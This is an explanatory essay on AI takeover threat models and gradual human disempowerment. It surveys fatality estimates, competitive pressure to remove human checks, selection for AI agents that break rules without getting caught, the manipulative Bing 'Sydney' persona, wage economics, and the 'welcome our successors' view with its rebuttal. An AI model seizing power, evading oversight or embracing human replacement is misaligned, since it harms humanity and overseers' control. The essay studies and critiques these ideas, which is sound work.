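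Greenblatt (2025), in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, divided the causes in a similar way and gave each one a probability. He works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. His figures assume a takeover, meaning that AIs acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power.

| Cause of death | Chance of killing a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
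|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not estimated separately | 5% |

He estimated that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of people on average, if industrial growth did not cause extinction. He put the overall chance of extinction at about 25 per cent. If people avoided extinction, he expected about 35 per cent of them to die on average, which brings the expected deaths to about half of everyone alive. Christiano gave the same figure, but for the chance that billions would die.

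The estimate for industrial growth comes almost entirely from guesses about w. Greenblatt thought there was an 85 per cent chance that the machines would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small reason would not be enough. Together these mean people would be spared about 70 per cent of the time, which he raised slightly to allow for stronger concern and for machines that did not want to expand quickly. A commenter on his notes put the chance of even slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If that chance were 15 per cent instead of 85, people would be spared only about 12 per cent of the time.

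Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so his percentages are most useful for showing which assumptions matter most. They also show that a person can reject the claim that extinction is nearly certain and still expect a takeover to kill billions of people.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), thought such intermediate outcomes unlikely. He expected people to fight back as soon as they saw that the oceans were about to boil. They would either defeat the machine early or give it a reason to exterminate them, so probably either few people or nearly everyone would die. He estimated that a takeover would kill about 89 per cent of people on average. He also doubted that a rogue machine would calculate its costs carefully, because he thought present-day AI systems that defy people usually do so in an irrational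 state.

Levin's point about resistance is a good objection to the idea that people would die passively as a side effect of industry, but it is weaker against a machine so far ahead that it could overcome resistance with almost no effort. Such a machine could keep people alive using few of its resources, but it would not necessarily leave them alone. Greenblatt estimated that preserving the Earth as it is would probably take less than a billionth of the machine's resources, while keeping people only as copies of their brains in a computer might take about a trillionth. Keeping living bodies in shelters would fall between the two. A machine willing to use only the smaller amounts might boil the oceans and still save everyone. The survivors would have lost their land and their work, and would depend on the machine for air and food.

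## Why being supplanted is considered more dangerous

People who depended on a machine for air and food could live comfortably as long as it kept supplying them. Being supplanted is considered more dangerous than being ignored because of what would happen if the machine stopped.

The argument has three premises. The first is that people lose their means of living when a machine supplants them, but not when it ignores them. The second is that supplanted people would find it very hard to regain what they had lost. The third is that they would have nothing to bargain with once nobody needed their work or consent. If these premises are true, supplanted people would depend entirely on the goodwill of whoever or whatever had taken over, and could do nothing if that goodwill ran out.

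The claim about means of living follows almost directly from the definitions of the two outcomes, so it is hard to dispute but proves little by itself. People who have lost all say in public decisions may still eat well. Whether they could recover if their supplies stopped matters more. Suppose the chance of that happening is 1 per cent each year. If people could restore supplies in ten years on average, and survived the wait, they would spend about 9 per cent of the time without them. If they could never restore them, the chance that supplies had already stopped would be 63 per cent after a century and would keep rising towards 100 per cent.

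### Losing influence without a conflict

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes how machines could supplant people through ordinary competition, without attacking anyone. A company's managers begin by checking everything that its AI produces. After a year without a serious mistake, the checks look like a waste of money and the managers drop them. Later they find that the AI plans a better campaign without detailed instructions, so they give it access to the company's bank account, and eventually the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to their rivals, and Hendrycks expects countries to face the same pressure. Each step may make sense for whoever takes it, even if hardly anybody would have chosen the result.

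Hendrycks also expects competition to change the AIs. Natural selection needs only a population whose members differ, pass on their traits and vary in how well they spread, and AI agents could meet those conditions. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so he expects agents with the looser rule to do better and companies to copy them. If one agent in 100 started with the looser rule, and those agents multiplied 5 per cent faster in each round of copying, they would be the majority after 95 rounds. A round might take minutes or months. He calls the resulting trait selfishness, meaning the agents pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

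But selection favours whatever the surroundings reward, which need not be selfishness. People turned wolves into dogs by breeding from the ones that suited them. Customers and courts might likewise favour law-abiding AIs, if they could tell which ones were breaking the law. If courts caught only one offence in ten, a fine of $1 million would deter only offences that earned less than $100,000. Hendrycks describes his scenario as speculative and far from certain. His account of managers dropping their checks is more convincing than his account of selfish AIs, partly because it would apply even if every AI did exactly what its owners asked.

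Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop that possibility in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to work without people.

In the United States, pay for work amounts to about 60 per cent of GDP (the total value of what the country produces), and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. Companies make what people want because people have money, and they have it mainly because companies need their work. If machines did the work, the money would go to the machines' owners, or even to the machines, and companies would make what they wanted instead. The change could begin before any machine was ready. Students who expect a job to disappear do not train for it, which leaves employers short of skilled people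 and gives them another reason to automate. The shortage also makes the change harder to undo, since training a surgeon takes a decade or more, and longer if everyone who could teach surgery has retired.

The argument about culture is similar. Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep such an ideology going without any human followers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises this point in particular, because ideas' dependence on human minds kept people productive and therefore alive.

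Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the harm was small. The example is also weak evidence that machines can sustain a culture by themselves, since Sydney spread because people found it interesting.

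Governments have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the spread of schooling and political rights to these needs. They expect the pressure to weaken once most tax revenue comes from AI and automated police and soldiers replace people who might have refused an order. Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil or similar income and so depends less on its citizens. Such governments are often less accountable to their people. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can outlast the needs that helped to create them. Nobody knows how long they would last under a government that didn't need its citizens for anything, because no such government has existed.

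Using one of these systems to repair another may only move the problem. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent poverty. But citizens would then depend for their income on a government that no longer needed revenue from them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

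### What comparative advantage guarantees

The claim that supplanted people would have nothing to bargain with seems to contradict comparative advantage, the principle that even a party that is worse at everything can gain from trade.

Suppose a machine can cook 20 meals or repair 10 engines in an hour, while a person can cook four meals or repair one engine. The machine is better at both jobs, but it gives up only two meals to repair an engine, whereas the person gives up four. Suppose they agree to trade three meals for a repair. The person cooks for an hour, trades three of the four meals and keeps one. Working alone for that hour, the person could have repaired the engine but would have had nothing to eat. The machine spends six minutes on the repair, in which it could have cooked two meals, and receives three, so each ends up one meal better off.

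Comparative advantage guarantees little, as the same example shows. The machine can cook in 12 minutes the four meals that take a person an hour, so the person's hour is worth at most 12 minutes of machine time. If an hour of machine time costs $500, the person can earn up to $100 an hour. If it costs $1, the person can earn at most 20 cents. About a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished, although each has a comparative advantage in something.

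The economics writer Noah Smith argues that machine time could stay expensive in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post that he republished with clarifications two years later. He imagines a unit of computing power that could provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor provides an appointment worth $200. Using the unit for medicine would mean losing $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the AI does the engineering and the person sees the patient. Smith does not think cheaper computing would change this, because a richer world would keep finding more valuable uses for AI, which would keep up the cost of diverting it to ordinary jobs. He also thinks very rich customers would pay $300 for a haircut.

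This assumes that the more valuable uses of computing power never run out. If there were 1,000 engineering jobs worth $2,000 each and enough computing power for 1,500 jobs, the remaining 500 jobs' worth would go into medicine, where it would compete with human doctors. Adding more computing power would lower the price of an appointment, and doctors' pay with it.

Smith says good jobs for everyone are possible, though many readers wrongly thought he called them certain. His argument depends on a constraint that limits AI but not people. A shortage of advanced chips is one, and he notes that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. Energy is different, because people need it too. If turning more energy into more AI were easy, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith points to the Colorado River, where farming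 companies use most of the water and households sometimes go short, and to India in the late nineteenth century, where cash crops probably worsened a famine that killed millions.

He expects governments to step in before that happens, and he now wants laws to stop data centres from using too much energy and land. The proposal is sensible, but it means the optimistic case depends on people keeping control of public decisions, which supplanted people might already have lost.

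Horses show what can happen to a worker whose comparative advantage is worth less than the cost of keeping it. They could still pull things after the motor car arrived, but the number of horses has fallen by about 40 per cent worldwide since 1890, and by about 90 per cent in Europe. Smith explains that horses became too expensive to keep, even though food was getting cheaper, because the urban land used for stables and the time owners spent on horses had become more valuable for other purposes.

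People have advantages that horses lacked. They can learn new jobs, use machines to make their own work more productive, and own the machines that compete with them. A shareholder in an AI company might grow richer as wages fell. These advantages are a good reason to doubt that people as a whole would be supplanted as horses were, but they offer less protection to someone who owns nothing and lives by working.

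### Wages when machines can do any job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out what would happen to wages if machines could do every kind of work, given enough computing power. Restrepo is an economist at Yale, and discloses that he sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In his model, the wage of a worker whose job machines also do settles at

W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to replace the worker, and A is the value of what an extra unit of computing power produces. A machine's ability to do a job therefore does not push the wage to zero, because using the machine there means taking it away from something else.

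In the model, people also could not keep the most important jobs to themselves. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, such as producing energy or delivering food. Suppose people did all the deliveries and machines did everything else. As computing power grew, other output would rise while deliveries stayed the same, and it would soon be worth using some machines for deliveries.

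People might keep what Restrepo calls supplementary work, which is work the economy can grow without, such as live performance or hospitality. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most jobs are not important enough to automate. The prediction is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the model employers leave these jobs to people when there are so many workers that wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

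As computing power grows, the share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. Once machines have taken over the bottlenecks, labour's share can be no larger than

H / (Q + H)

where H is the computing power needed to replace all human work and Q is the amount that exists. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for one brain, and puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21. Taking the lower estimate and four billion workers, H is 4 × 10^25. If capacity doubled every year, Q would equal H after about 15 years, which would limit workers to half of all income. After about 22 years they would be limited to 1 per cent. Those dates are only illustrations, since estimates for the brain differ a hundredfold and computers may never use their operations as efficiently as brains do.

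A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo shows that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so if they choose to work in the wider economy instead, they must earn at least as much there. But in his model A settles at a fixed value, so wages stop growing while the economy keeps growing, whereas Smith thinks pay would rise without limit.

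The zone needs land and energy, and it would have to buy them in competition with machines. Restrepo accepts this, but expects AI to increase the supply of both. He adds that even if it did not, the combined income from wages and land would still rise. That would help landowners much more than tenants.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper, consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but workers today are somewhere in between and could lose from further automation. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of people's jobs. Scarce materials such as rare earths could also limit growth, and the owners of AI might become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth. However, Thompson and colleagues expect the change to be slow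 in some fields, citing a study of jobs that computer vision can already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but that in his imagined future "we would not be missed". If workers' share of income were 1 per cent, a strike by every one of them would reduce output by about 1 per cent. Each worker might be well paid for what they add and still have no leverage, because bargaining power depends on what others lose when everyone walks out.

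### Paying for help that costs too much

A person's work may also be worth less than nothing to an employer. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?), a reply to Smith, points out that workers use up more than their own time. Few patients would want a human surgeon if a machine had a better success rate, and a company would hesitate to let a person drive a van if machines drove more safely. Explaining a small job to a person might take longer than having a machine do it.

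Suppose a job uses $1,000 of materials, of which a person spoils 5 per cent and a machine spoils 1 per cent. If the machine's time costs $10, its time and spoiled materials cost $20 in total. The person spoils $50 of materials, so they are too expensive even if they work for nothing. If the machine's time cost $100 instead, an employer could pay the person up to $60. This reply therefore does not refute Smith by itself, but it shows that machine time has to be even more expensive than his simple example suggests before everyone can find work.

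Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare Restrepo's model with an older argument about ants. A common objection to the idea that a superintelligence would trade with humans is that humans do not trade with ants. One answer is that humans would trade with ants if they could talk to them. Ants could clean the inside of pipes, keep other insects off crops, or leave a kitchen when asked. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which might cost $3, and they could probably clear the crumbs from a small cafeteria for $5. A human cleaner charges several times that for an hour. No such deal exists because ants cannot understand the offer or remember a promise. A superintelligence could explain an offer to people, and people can keep promises.

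Weakness alone doesn't rule out trade. But a deal with ants would make sense only if nobody could get the same work done more cheaply. Someone who could build a tiny robot that cost less to run than an ant, or breed ants that worked for less, would not need to negotiate with the existing ants. Similarly, people who wanted help from wolves ended up with dogs. A superintelligence might well need people at first, to run power stations or build its equipment, and then need them less each year as it found replacements.

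Some possible deals are also closer to threats. An ant colony that agreed to leave a house in return for its life would be better off only compared with being killed, an alternative the other side had created.

Those with nothing to bargain with are sometimes still protected. Parents feed their babies, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals, though neither babies nor animals can bargain for this treatment. These protections have lasted a long time, but they depend on people who care about the weaker party and have the power to help.

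### Whether being ignored is safer

In the 1990s, vultures in India began to die in enormous numbers because farmers were giving their cattle a painkiller that poisoned the birds when they fed on the carcasses. Nobody had wanted to harm the vultures or take anything from them. People have also wiped out many species by clearing forests and draining marshes, usually without thinking about the animals. A machine indifferent to people might therefore be as deadly as one whose goal was to replace them.

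Clearing a forest takes over the resources its animals live on, so under the definitions used here those animals were supplanted, and their fate is not evidence against the ranking. The vultures are a harder case because they kept their territory and their food, but the food had become poisonous. People might similarly keep their farms and parliaments while a machine's waste heat or chemicals made the farms useless. One could reply that these people have lost the resources they live by and so are no longer just being ignored. But that reply makes being ignored safer only by definition, since anyone who is harmed no longer counts as ignored.

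A better defence of the ranking is that people who still have their own factories, armies and governments can respond when something goes wrong. The vultures depended on the Indian government to ban the painkiller, which it did in 2006. People whom a machine ignored could look for the cause of a problem, move, build shelters or ask the machine to stop. Supplanted people would have fewer of these options. The options would be worth little, though, if the harm came too quickly for anyone to use them, or if the machine was strong enough to carry on regardless.

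Being ignored might also be a step towards being supplanted. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose influence compared with machines, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. People could pass from one to the other without noticing a sharp change. Suppose people and machines start with equal incomes and spend the same share on renting from a fixed supply of land. If people's income grows by 5 per cent a year and the machines' income doubles every year, after ten years people will have 63 per cent more money but only about 0.16 per cent of the rented land. People who owned land could refuse to rent it out, so tenants would suffer first.

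This kind of drift is not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Ten years of doubling would require many new chip factories and power stations, and a society with mass unemployment and soaring rents might stop building them. But unrest could also push a government to rely more on AI, particularly for policing, so interruptions would not necessarily help the people who caused them.

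If being ignored does lead to being supplanted, the two are stages of one process, and the time between them matters more than which is worse. People could limit the machines' use of land and energy more easily during the earlier stage, but they would have less reason to, since most of them would be getting richer.

### The case for welcoming successors

Some people accept that machines may supplant humans but do not think it would be a disaster. Larry Page, co-founder of Google, is the best-known example. According to Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, Page argued that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that people should let the best minds win. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* takes this account from a Wall Street Journal essay, which says the view is niche but has influential believers.

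Elon Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. The Christian Post reports that Tegmark dates the quarrel to a 2015 party, while Walter Isaacson's book about Musk puts it in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. These accounts are a poor guide to Page's reasons because they are other people's recollections, mostly those of Musk, who disagreed with Page.

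Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program with rewards), has defended a similar view. He asked an audience to imagine that AIs refuse to cooperate, take over and kill everyone, and asked whether this would be so bad. He said that humans had many predecessors and that it was arrogant to think the human form should last forever.

Yudkowsky and Soares quote and answer Sutton in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of their book's companion. They say they care about minds of every kind, including ones that run on transistors and have values quite unlike their own. But they argue that killing everyone alive would be a tragedy whatever came afterwards, and that what came afterwards would probably be worthless. They think a superintelligence might not be conscious and, even if it were, would be unlikely to want to fill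 the universe with other conscious beings who enjoyed their lives.

They argue that most possible minds would not share their respect for other minds. Anyone who hopes for a future with many kinds of beings therefore has a reason not to give complete power to a mind that would prevent the others from existing. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI burns every living thing for fuel and builds galaxies full of puppet shows. The result is extremely complex because no two shows are alike, but nobody is watching, not even the AI, which never had any feelings.

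This answer relies on a prediction about what a hastily built superintelligence would value, and nobody can test it yet. Someone who expected AIs trained on human writing to keep some human values could reasonably doubt it. But the welcoming view also relies on a prediction, because letting the best minds win makes sense only if those minds are good in some way that matters. Winning doesn't show that they are. Rats that reach an island often wipe out its ground-nesting birds simply because they are good at finding eggs. If Hendrycks is right about selection, the AIs that won would be the ones best at spreading.

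Sutton's comparison with earlier species is also weaker than it looks. Human ancestors became modern humans over hundreds of thousands of years, mostly as children outlived their parents, and no generation had to kill the one before. Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to new minds one day surpassing humanity, and they think people should eventually build superintelligence, after learning far more about how to make minds whose future would be worth having.
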